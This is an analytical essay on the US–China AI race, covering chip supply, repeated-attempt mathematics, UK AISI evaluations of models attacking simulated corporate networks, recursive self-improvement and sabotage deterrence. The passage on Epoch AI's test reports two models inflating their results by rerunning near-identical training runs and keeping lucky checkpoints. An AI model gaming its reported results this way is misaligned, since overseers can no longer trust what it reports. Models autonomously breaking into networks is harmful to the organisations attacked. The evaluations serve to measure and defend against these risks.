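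Patel objected that Chinese chips could have almost ten times less memory bandwidth than Nvidia's newest. That isn't true of Huawei's 910C, but it could become true of later Chinese chips. Heim reports that before the United States restricted advanced memory in December 2024, Chinese companies stockpiled enough to last a few years. When that runs out, Huawei may have to use the older type of memory that Patel had in mind.

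Huang is right that energy is not the obstacle. The 300,000 Huawei chips would draw about 210 megawatts and the 100,000 Nvidia chips about 100, a difference of roughly a tenth of a large power station's output. His comparison with Hopper is too generous to Huawei. In DeepSeek's tests, a 910C reached about 60 per cent of an H100's performance, but at that rate China would need only about 1.7 910Cs to match each H100.

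It is much harder for China to get that many chips. The largest American data centre has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, so China would need about 2.5 million Huawei 910Cs to match it. Blablová and Rahman report that Huawei aimed to make 400,000 Ascend 910-series chips in 2025. They also report that SMIC, which manufactures most of Huawei's chips, gets fewer than half of them to work, compared with about 90 per cent at TSMC. Even on the Institute for Progress's highest estimate, all the chips Huawei makes in 2026 would provide just over a quarter of that data centre's compute.

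If China has plenty of electricity and too few chips, Huang's point about energy is a reason not to sell it more of them.

### When the chips have to work together

Three older chips can replace one new chip most easily when the work divides into separate jobs. If a state wants to run many copies of a model, each group of chips can run its own copies without exchanging data with the other groups. In a training run, all the chips work on the same model and have to exchange results constantly, so slow links make them sit idle.

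Huawei has improved the links between its chips but is still behind Nvidia. Its CloudMatrix 384 system connects 384 chips through a network with less than half the bandwidth of Nvidia's, according to Blablová and Rahman. In 2025, ByteDance and Tencent planned to use Huawei's chips for inference and save their Nvidia chips for training. The training runs Huawei had disclosed by then used only several thousand chips, while frontier runs used hundreds of thousands. DeepSeek's attempt to train V5 on Huawei's chips will be better evidence of how well they work for training than their specifications are.

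Large clusters also break down more often. Suppose each chip fails once in five years on average. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, one fails about every 26 minutes, and in a cluster of 300,000, one fails about every nine minutes. If every failure stops the whole cluster for five minutes, the smaller cluster loses about a fifth of its time and the larger one more than half. Engineers can reduce these losses with spare chips and faster restarts, but they have three times as many failures to handle in the larger cluster of older chips. Developers also complain that Huawei's software crashes frequently.

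Another problem is that the largest models have to fit into the memory of closely linked chips. China's older Nvidia chips are mostly in servers of eight. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory, which isn't enough for a model with a trillion weights at one byte each. Eight B200s have about 1,500 gigabytes, half of what Zhipu's planned GLM-5.5 would need for its three trillion weights. Nvidia now also sells racks that link 72 chips so closely that they work almost like one machine, and a rack of 72 B200s has almost 14,000 gigabytes.

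A state that has only eight-chip servers could still run the very large models of the next few years by dividing each model among several servers. The parts would then have to exchange data for every token over slower connections than those inside each server. Each copy of the model would therefore work more slowly, and adding more servers wouldn't remove the delay.

The argument is also mainly about old Nvidia servers. Huawei's CloudMatrix system has about 49,000 gigabytes of memory, more than three times as much as the Nvidia rack, so it can hold very large models. Matching 100,000 B200s would take about 780 of these systems, and it is unclear how quickly Huawei can build them.

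Older chips can therefore replace newer ones fairly well for running many copies of a medium-sized model, but less well for training a frontier model or running a very large one quickly. In both cases, China needs several times as many chips, which it does not yet have.

### A hundred attempts at one per cent

Weaker models can also make up for quality with numbers, by trying again. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, all of *k* independent attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The probability that at least one succeeds is

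1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

A model that succeeds one per cent of the time therefore has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. The table shows how quickly a large number of attempts can make up for a low chance of success:

| Chance per attempt | 100 attempts | 10,000 attempts | 1 million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 63% | over 99.9% |
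| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 1% | 63% |
| Zero | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If a model has a small chance *p* of succeeding on each attempt, it needs about 1/*p* attempts to reach a 63 per cent chance of at least one success, and three times as many to reach 95 per cent. If the leader's model succeeds once in ten attempts and the rival's once in a thousand, the rival needs about a hundred times as many attempts. A model below a capability threshold has no chance of success, however many attempts it makes.

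An early experiment showed how much repetition can achieve. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, gave a DeepSeek model a set of real software problems. It solved 15.9 per cent of them when it had one attempt at each, and 56 per cent when it had 250. The best system of the time solved 43 per cent with one attempt, so a weaker model with many attempts beat a stronger one with a single attempt. (The stronger system would presumably also have done better with 250.)

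The same result shows that the formula can overestimate the gain from repeated attempts. If the model had had a 15.9 per cent chance of solving every problem on each attempt, 250 attempts would have solved nearly all of them. In fact, 44 per cent remained unsolved, because the average combined problems the model could often solve with problems on which it had almost no chance. More attempts help little when a model keeps making the same mistake, so a state can't use an average success rate to estimate what a million copies will achieve.

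### When more attempts stop helping

Someone also has to recognise a successful attempt. Having 100 answers is hardly better than having one if nobody can tell which is right. Brown and colleagues note that repeated attempts directly improve results in fields such as programming and formal proof, where a computer can check the answers.

An imperfect check limits what repetition can achieve. Suppose a check accepts every correct answer but also accepts a fraction *f* of the wrong ones. The first answer that passes is then correct with probability

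*p* / (*p* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

If a check wrongly accepts one per cent of bad answers, the answers it accepts from a model that is right one per cent of the time are correct only half the time. For a model that is right 20 per cent of the time, 96 per cent of accepted answers are correct. More attempts don't change these percentages, so the weaker model can't catch up by trying more often. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan made this argument in 2024 about software tests that miss some errors.

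Hackers can check their results unusually well, because an attack either works or doesn't. But a failed attempt may set off an alarm. Suppose each attempt on a network has a one per cent chance of success and a five per cent chance of alerting defenders, who then shut the attacker out for good. Even with unlimited attempts, the attacker's chance of getting in is 1/(1 + 5), or about 17 per cent. If a better model raises the chance of success per attempt to 20 per cent, with the same risk of an alarm, the overall chance of getting in rises to 80 per cent.

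This limit applies to attacks on a single network. An attacker that doesn't care which hospital or company it breaks into can move on to the next, and will still get into about 17 per cent of them, so more copies mean more victims. Setting off alarms is, or was until recently, a serious risk for AI attackers. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said in March 2026 that attacks by the models of the time tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect.

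### One long run, many short ones, or a team

A state can also use its compute to let each copy work for longer. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared this with running more copies. They gave six American models the same total number of tokens, either in one long run or in ten shorter ones, and counted a task as solved if any of the ten runs solved it.

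| Benchmark | Type of task | One long run | Ten short runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Medical questions | 50.1% | 78.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench | Work on a computer's command line | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics, with code | 62.5% | 65.3% |

Ten short runs helped a lot with questions that a model can answer in one go, but little with tasks that require it to build on its own earlier work. The gains on the questions also depend on somebody picking out the right answer. When models could submit repeated answers to Humanity's Last Exam, their scores rose by 25 points with feedback on whether each answer was right, and by only nine points without it.

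Newer models gained less from the extra runs on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, the three newest did better with a single long run, although that test had only 12 problems. This suggests that many independent attempts become less useful as models improve, but total compute still helps because a good model can do more with a long run.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* finds that the number of tokens an AI agent needs for a task grows roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. An agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work, and billions for a week's work. When AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million tokens per task to 50 million, the length of cyber task that the best models could complete 80 per cent of the time rose from about two hours to 14. A state that splits its tokens among many very short runs may therefore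 fail at a task that a single long run using the same total would have completed.

Copies can also work as a team, dividing a task and sharing what they learn. The benefit depends on how much of the task they can do at the same time. If a fraction *s* of the work has to happen in sequence, *n* copies finish the task faster than one copy by a factor of

1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*).

Under Amdahl's law, the part of a task that has to happen in sequence limits how much extra copies of a model can speed it up. If that part is a tenth of the work, ten copies finish about five times as fast as one, 100 copies about nine times as fast, and a million copies only about ten times as fast. A search for flaws in thousands of programs can be divided almost perfectly, since each copy can take a different program, but an intrusion divides badly if each step depends on what the previous one revealed. A state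 with a million copies can therefore attack many networks at once, but it can't use them all to get through one network in a few seconds.

### What larger budgets achieve in hacking

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* provides the best evidence on trading quality for quantity in a dangerous field. In its hacking tests, success rates rose by about the same amount each time the number of tokens doubled. About eight per cent of the tasks were solved only when the token limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. Runs at that limit cost about $10 on average, so a state would need a huge stock of chips only if it wanted to make such runs against many targets.

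However, each further improvement takes more tokens. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds five per cent of the time with two million tokens and 30 per cent with 50 million. Its success rate rises by a little over five percentage points per doubling, so the next five points would take another 50 million tokens. AISI's partner in the study, the security company Irregular, also found that the total cost of each success eventually rises, because the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong.

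In AISI's tests of complete cyber attacks, using a better model helped more than using more tokens. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on the simulated 32-step attack on a company network in which GLM-5.2 later trailed by about seven months. Using ten times as many tokens improved performance by at most 59 per cent. With 10 million tokens, the average number of completed steps rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o (August 2024) to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

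If that growth was steady, the number of steps models completed doubled about every seven months, so on this test a seven-month lag was a bigger handicap than having a tenth as many tokens per attempt. The comparison is rough, because some steps are much harder than others and GPT-4o started close to zero.

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps of a simulated network attack. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. At that rate, an attacker has a 97 per cent chance of at least one success in ten attempts, so repetition can make up for a model's unreliability. Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never reached the end, so the same calculation can't be made for it. The simulated network was an easy target, though, with no active defenders and no penalty for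 setting off alarms.

Tests of Chinese models in July found the same limit and also showed that repeated attempts can be cheap. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that a full run on the network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On narrower tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the DeepSeek model 28 cents. A rival using the DeepSeek model could therefore complete about 45 times as many of those tasks for the same money.

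The DeepSeek model didn't get as far into the network as a Claude model from seven months earlier. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then got stuck, although it could use up to 100 million tokens. One Opus run cost as much as 71 DeepSeek runs, but those runs would have been of little use if they had all stopped at the same step. AISI couldn't tell whether the models lacked a particular hacking skill or the ability to keep a long plan going.

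*Sovereign by necessity?*, which discusses a joint British and American assessment from late July, concludes that a few closed models are no longer the only ones that can carry out complete attacks on weakly defended company networks.

### A test that only the newest models passed

AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. The NCSC helped review the design. The network represents a company that does sensitive research, and unlike the earlier network, it has strong protections and no deliberately planted way in. A model passes if it gains administrative control of the research systems without human help.

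AISI published the results in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* on December 1, 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and that an unrelated technical fault ended a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run.

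GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73 million tokens and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The fastest run of all took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026).

The network was easier to attack than a well-run real one. It had automatic protection but no people or AI systems responding to the attack, and AISI had to switch off one of Windows' security features for technical reasons. A configuration error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. OpenAI's usual safeguards were off, which matters less if the attacker is a state with its own model. The network had no cloud services, real users or old equipment, so it is also a poor guide to how models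 would perform against a typical company.

The test can't quite show that GPT-5.6 Sol was below a capability threshold and GPT-6 Astra above it. If GPT-5.6 Sol had 12 attempts, a model with a true success rate as high as 22 per cent would still fail all of them about one time in 20. If GPT-5.6 Sol's true rate was five per cent, a state could make 60 attempts for about $10,000, at $168 each, and have a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. Twelve failures therefore show that a model is unreliable, but not that a state with plenty of compute couldn't use it.

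Irregular's own tests, reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, also suggest that much of the difference between the two models is in reliability. The tests were attacks against real software and hardware. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded at 17 per cent of the hard challenges and GPT-6 Astra at 39 per cent. If Sol's failures had been a matter of chance, three attempts at each challenge would have matched Astra's rate. On the easy challenges, where the rates were 14 and 63 per cent, it would have needed seven. Neither model solved any of the "Elite" challenges, and this is the best evidence in these results for a threshold that more attempts may not overcome.

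### Why many chips lower the threshold

Long tasks can behave as if they had a threshold even when no single step is impossible. Suppose a task has 32 steps, a model has the same chance of getting each one right, and any mistake ends the attempt. The chance of completing the task is the chance per step multiplied by itself 32 times. At $85 per attempt, the price of a full Claude run on AISI's older network, repetition would cost the following:

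| Chance per step | Chance of completing all 32 | Attempts for a 63% chance | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.4% | 29 | $2,500 |
| 80% | 0.08% | 1,260 | $107,000 |
| 70% | 0.001% | 91,000 | $7.7 million |
| 50% | about 1 in 4 billion | 4.3 billion | $365 billion |

Real agents can often correct a mistake and continue, so these numbers overstate the difficulty. But they show why the threshold depends on who is attacking. A criminal with a few thousand dollars needs a model that gets each step right about 90 per cent of the time. A state willing to spend millions on an important target could manage with 70 per cent. At 50 per cent, even a state would have to wait for a better model. A rival with many chips can therefore do some tasks before its models can do them reliably, so the leader's advantage protects against it for less time.

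A rival that makes up for a weaker model with more attempts can attack fewer targets at once. If a model needs 1,260 attempts per network, a state with a million copies can work on only about 800 networks at a time. If a better model needs 29 attempts, the same number of copies can work on about 34,000. Better models and more chips therefore multiply each other's effect, and a state with many copies of a poor model is much less dangerous than you would expect from the number of copies.

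Quantity helps most when a task can be split into separate pieces, a computer can check the results and failed attempts have little consequence. Searching a large amount of software for flaws and breaking into whichever organisations are badly protected both fit this description. A rival that is half a year behind can do both on a large scale. AISI now limits models to 2.5 million tokens in some of its narrow cyber tests, because without the limit they succeed too often for AISI to measure how long a task they can handle.

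A capability threshold protects defenders more when the attacker has one particular target and few chances. An attacker on a closely watched network, for example, may not get a second attempt after failing. Much weapons research also allows only a limited number of attempts. A million copies of a model can propose a huge number of designs, but people have to build and test the promising ones, and a weak model's errors waste engineers' time and laboratory time. For these tasks, the quality of the rival's best model matters more than the number of its chips.

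The threshold protects defenders only until the rival's models improve. The NCSC expects open-weight models to reach hacking abilities comparable to GPT-6 Astra's during 2027, because such models have trailed the frontier by four to six months. It advises organisations to fix known flaws within hours instead of days, and to replace or disconnect internet-facing systems they can't fix or monitor.

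## Would AI that builds AI make the lead permanent?

The American lead has stayed at roughly half a year because both sides have improved at a similar pace. *Recursive self-improvement*, in which AI does some or all of the work of building the next generation of AI, could change that. The leader's better models could produce still better ones while the rival's researchers work at human speed, and a lead of a few months might grow until the rival's chips hardly mattered.

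In its December note, Rhodium Group calls this the fundamental question behind American technology controls. Full self-improvement, in which models build their successors with no human involved, might give the first country to reach it a decisive lead, or its effects might come gradually. Anthropic and many China hawks expect something close to a decisive lead, and they want to tighten controls while the United States still has far more compute. Huang and his allies think that self-improvement is another step in the normal development of AI, and that tighter controls would only speed up China's move to its own chips.

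### How a lead could grow

Suppose the leader automates its research in January and then makes four months' worth of ordinary progress every month. The rival, seven months behind, automates its own research in August. By then the leader has made 28 months' worth of progress. If the rival also speeds up fourfold, the gap stops growing. The rival is still seven months behind, but the difference in capability is as large as a 28-month lag would have been before automation.

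The lag itself grows only if the rival speeds up less than the leader, for example because it has fewer chips. If the rival only doubles its speed, it takes 24 months to cover what the leader covered in its first year. Because the rival started seven months late, it reaches that point 19 months after the leader, and the lag keeps growing.

The lag shrinks again if the leader runs out of easy improvements. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, predicts that AI will help with some parts of building a model much more than with others, which could produce a spurt of progress that then stalls. For example, if a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, even a brilliant AI can at most double its speed. A rival that goes through the same spurt a few months later would catch up while the leader was stuck.

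In a 2025 essay on export controls, Amodei wrote that a country whose AI helps to make smarter AI could turn a temporary lead into a "durable advantage". Whitfill and Wu quote this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) and examine the main objection, which is that AI researchers would soon run short of chips for their experiments.

### When research needs chips as well as ideas

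Economists describe this problem with a production function, a formula for the output that a given mix of inputs yields. In a common version, research output *Y* depends on the compute available for experiments, *K*, and on research labour, *L*, which can be human or AI:

*Y* = (*aK*ʳ + (1 − *a*)*L*ʳ)^(1/*r*)

Here *a* is the weight of compute, and *r* measures how easily one input can replace the other. At *r* = 1, the inputs are interchangeable. When *r* is below zero, a shortage of either limits output, however much there is of the other.

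With *r* = −1, *a* = 0.5 and *K* = 1, one unit of labour gives an output of 1, nine units give 1.8, and 99 give 1.98. Even unlimited AI labour gives at most 2, because the researchers have to wait for experiments to finish. A side with eight times the compute has a limit of 16, so it keeps an eightfold advantage if both sides have all the AI researchers they can use.

The hypothetical rival, with more chips than the leader but weaker models, has eight units of compute and ten of research labour, while the leader has one unit of compute and 1,000 of labour. At *r* = −1, the rival produces 8.9 and the leader only 2, so the rival should soon overtake. At *r* = 0.5, where labour can replace compute fairly well, the rival still produces about 9, but the leader produces 266 because its better models far outweigh the rival's extra chips.

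The rival's chips are still useful even then, because AI researchers run on chips too. If China had 40 per cent more chips, roughly what the H200 applications would have added, it could run 40 per cent more experiments and 40 per cent more AI researchers. The formula then gives 40 per cent more research at any value of *r*. The value of *r* determines whether better models can make up for having fewer chips.

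Small differences in *r* matter a great deal. With compute fixed and *a* = 0.5, unlimited AI labour could speed up research by these amounts:

| Value of *r* | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| −2 | 1.4-fold |
| −1 | 2-fold |
| −0.5 | 4-fold |
| −0.2 | 32-fold |
| 0 or above | No limit |

An economist would call compute a bottleneck in the first four rows. But a 32-fold speed-up would fit almost three years of research into a month, which is more than enough for a decisive lead.

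### Estimates that point in opposite directions

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how easily labour and compute can replace each other at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using data from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages in those years. If labs can easily replace labour with compute, they should have bought much more compute per employee as a result.

When labour became one per cent more expensive relative to compute, the labs' ratio of compute to staff rose by 2.58 per cent. An elasticity of substitution above 1 means that compute and labour replace each other well, and this one, 2.58, corresponds to an *r* of about 0.6. On this estimate, a shortage of chips would not stop AI systems that do research from speeding up progress.

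Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments instead of raw compute, assuming that a useful experiment has to be close to the size of a frontier model. Those models grew so quickly that the price of one experiment rose faster than wages, even though each unit of computing became cheaper. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

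Neither estimate deserves much confidence, because there are only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research compute. They assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research and development compute that year on experiments and 10 per cent on final training runs. The error does not matter if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed over the decade, the second estimate in particular could be badly wrong.

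The disagreement is mostly about whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Gundlach and colleagues found that the best-known improvements help mainly at large scale. This is some reason to think that small experiments aren't enough, and so that chips will keep limiting progress.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, is more doubtful about the bottleneck. He and Daniel Eth argued in 2025 that AI could set off a software intelligence explosion, in which each improvement to AI software speeds up the next while the stock of chips stays the same. Davidson thinks that very capable AI systems doing research would choose better experiments and learn more from small ones. He and Tom Houlden later estimated about a 60 per cent chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of progress into less than one.

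An explosion also requires AI to improve faster than new ideas become harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that progress would keep accelerating without extra people or chips if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is nine per cent. They think the figure has been rising, so they don't rule out that it will reach 15 per cent soon.

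Some of this literature leaves chips aside. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, models only the conditions under which AI can replace human thinking, and notes that a shortage of experimental compute could still prevent an explosion. A lead could also grow through money. A company with better models earns more and can buy more chips, which it can use to build better models. Export controls matter most here, because a Chinese lab may have the money and still be unable to buy the chips.

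### Can better models replace experimental compute?

The most direct evidence comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which tested whether AI models can choose good experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. Each model worked on eight open-ended AI research problems and described the experiments it wanted. A separate AI agent, the same one for everyone, wrote the code and ran it on a single H100 for up to 40 hours. The researchers also paid 24 human experts to attempt the problems under the same conditions, and used the best human attempt on each problem as the standard.

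Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same results as the best experts while using computing time 2.3 times as efficiently, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.4. The efficiency of the best models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since.

If the same were true of research at the frontier, a seven-month lag would put the rival at a fivefold disadvantage in how well it used its experimental chips, on top of having fewer of them. (Because the doubling time is uncertain, the figure could be anywhere from 2.6-fold to 17-fold.) On the old trend, the disadvantage would be 1.4-fold. A lag of the same length is therefore a bigger disadvantage than it used to be, which supports Amodei's view.

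It also suggests how a rival with many chips might compensate for a lag. Jaffe and Sherburn forced an older model, Opus 5.0, to keep thinking between experiments. It became about 1.4 times as efficient, equivalent to about six weeks of progress in models, while the total cost rose by half. The gain could be due to chance, but if it is real, a state with spare inference compute can make up part of its lag.

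There are good reasons to doubt that a doubling every three months also holds for whole laboratories. All eight problems came with a quick and reliable score, and when Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score on four of them, the efficiency of two models fell by roughly half. The quality of the models' final results, regardless of computing time, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no recent acceleration. The test also measured how quickly a model gets results from one chip, whereas frontier labs run thousands of chips at once. This lets them try more ideas, but they can't use the result of one experiment to design another that runs at the same time.

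None of the 540 AI submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a new invention. The best ones combined or modified published methods. The human experts didn't invent anything either, and forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to do so. The result is therefore weaker evidence against AI's ability to invent than it seems.

Epoch AI tested invention more directly by giving GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 GPU-hours to devise a new training method (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It compared their results with those of a method from a recent paper that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Sol achieved 15 per cent of that method's gain, after an adjustment for Sol's slower training, apparently by copying older work. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

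Both models then made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the lucky ones. Fable 5 described this in its notes as a way "to fish for better checkpoints". A lab that used such models as researchers would have to check everything they reported, which takes the human time that automation is supposed to save. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which had probably learned about the human method in training, did better but didn't match it.

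One paper is a small sample, but a second test gave a similar result. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents worked on two questions that researchers had already answered in unpublished work, and those researchers rejected both of the agents' papers. So in autumn 2026, AI is excellent at improving something it can measure but poor at finding a new research direction. It can speed up the leader's research, but the leader still needs its human researchers.

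### What the labs report about themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic both say that AI is speeding up their work. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Each researcher was also running more experiments than ever, though OpenAI had more chips by then. But people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI expects compute to become a more important limit as other limits disappear.

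Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also reports that the company's engineers were merging eight times as much code per day in spring 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic admits that this overstates the gain in productivity. In one safety project, two people closed 23 per cent of a performance gap in a week, while Claude agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using $18,000 of compute. The agents' result did not carry over well to full-sized models.

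Anthropic also predicts that once AI can build its own successor, the pace of progress will depend on how much compute is available and how quickly AI finds ways to use it better. This is close to the view that chips determine who leads. It fits Anthropic's policy, since export controls can protect a lead that depends on compute. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark puts the chance that a model fully trains its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60 per cent.

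The best outside check comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises METR's report of November 5. METR found that Anthropic's models, including three unreleased ones, have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (range 1.5 to 2.8). It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, and attributes most of it to AI.

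Staff with access to the best internal model told METR that it made them about 12 times as productive. If they are right, something other than their productivity is holding research back, because progress has less than doubled. The production function with *r* = −1 happens to fit this well, since a 12-fold rise in labour raises output 1.85-fold. With *r* = 0.6, the value from Whitfill and Wu's first estimate, output would have risen more than fivefold.

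But the staff's 12-fold estimate is probably wrong. METR (2026), assessing an earlier Anthropic risk report, found that the company's staff survey was weak evidence, partly because people struggle to estimate such things accurately. If AI has made the staff three times as productive, an *r* of 0.6 fits the 1.9-fold speed-up just as well. The 12-fold figure is also for the newest model, whereas the speed-up is an average over a year.

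METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, which counts against the view that chips already limit it. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the published version, so outsiders can't check METR's finding.

The United States has better models and more chips, so its lead could grow whether models or chips matter more. If the acceleration continues for another year, a Chinese lab that is still seven months behind will face a wider capability gap than it does today. The evidence is too weak to show that the gap would keep growing if China got most of the chips it wants.

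### Would a much larger lead disarm the rival?

Even a lead equal to several years of ordinary progress would not by itself remove the weapons a rival already has. The leader would have to use its better AI to develop defenses against them, such as sensors that find submarines or interceptors that stop missiles, and then build those in large numbers. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help AI to improve AI, from broad ones, which are useful elsewhere, and show that narrow abilities can accelerate without broad ones doing so. Anthropic likewise doesn't expect self-improvement to change industrial production immediately.

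Software is the exception, because AI can change it without a factory. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardened network on every attempt, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. A leader ahead by several gaps of that size might be able to break into the rival's data centres and shut down the AI copies running there. It could also repair its own software before those copies found the flaws. That would remove much of the danger from large numbers of chips, but only if hospitals, power companies and open-source maintainers installed the repairs far faster than they did in 2026.

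Nuclear forces are much harder to neutralise, since the leader would need to disable almost all of them at once and be sure that it had. The leader could therefore plausibly gain a decisive advantage over a rival's hackers well before it gained one over the rival's armed forces. In the meantime, the rival can see its position getting worse and still has the means to respond.

### Sabotage before the lead becomes decisive

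Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that if one state came close to AI that could dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They expected rivals to start with spies and covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, to bomb data centres. They reasoned that since every state knows this, none should dare to try for dominance. They called this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and thought it already described the position of the great powers.

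If they are right, a large lead can make the leader less safe. A rival can tolerate staying half a year behind, but if it expects to become powerless, it has a reason to attack while it still can.

Critics doubt that the threat would work as a deterrent. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who writes on AI policy, argued that states can't observe AI progress the way they can observe a missile launch, that nobody has agreed on what would justify an attack, and that sabotage might only delay a project. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, argued that a state that watches data centres and chip purchases could miss a breakthrough in algorithms, or mistake an ordinary project for a dangerous one and attack it.

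Events in 2026 have strengthened these objections. Rhodium Group describes self-improvement as a spectrum with no single threshold, so there is no obvious moment at which a rival should act. METR found that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from unreleased models, and a foreign government would need good spies to learn how capable those models were.

The amount of American hardware also makes sabotage less effective. If China has access to about six million H100-equivalents and the United States has six times as many, the largest American data centre holds about four per cent of the American total. Destroying it would set one company back badly but would hardly change the balance between the countries. To cancel a sixfold advantage by force, China would have to disable five-sixths of America's AI chips, which would mean open war. Quietly corrupting one lab's training runs would be easier,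 but the lab could start again once it noticed.

The argument Hendrycks and his co-authors make doesn't require sabotage to be certain to work, though. A modest chance of losing a year's work, or of starting a war, might make a government cautious. The threat of sabotage works less well on private companies racing each other, and it doesn't reassure a rival that can't tell how close they are.

More openness could help with that, but some of the information that would show Beijing whether it has reason to panic would also help Chinese labs catch up. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in METR's report, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster.

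## What nuclear arms competition shows

The United States once had the kind of technological lead that some people expect from self-improving AI. From July 1945 to August 1949 it was the only country with atomic bombs, while the Soviet Union had the larger army. For much of the Cold War that followed, American strategists argued about whether the quality or the number of weapons mattered more.

### Four years with the only bombs

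The American armed forces shrank from about 12 million people at the end of the Second World War to about 1.5 million in 1947. Soviet forces shrank too, but still had almost three million in 1948, many of them in central Europe. The United States relied on the atomic bomb to make up the difference, but it had only about a dozen bombs in 1947 and about 50 in 1948. A dozen bombs could have destroyed several cities, but they wouldn't have stopped an army spread across half a continent.

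The American nuclear monopoly didn't keep the Soviet Union from tightening its hold on Eastern Europe or blockading West Berlin. In his 1988 article *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons*, Columbia political scientist Robert Jervis accepts that the United States didn't dare to free Eastern Europe even when it alone had the bomb. The prospect of a conventional war was enough to deter it. The bomb may have helped to prevent a Soviet attack on Western Europe, though nobody can show that Stalin wanted one.

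The American lead in nuclear weapons was also shorter than the United States expected. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949, just over four years after the first American test. That summer, the CIA had considered mid-1953 the most likely date. Spies had given Soviet scientists detailed information about the American design. The lead in hydrogen bombs was shorter still. The United States tested its first in November 1952. Nine months later, the Soviet Union tested a bomb that got part of its energy from fusion, and in November 1955 it tested one that worked like the American design.

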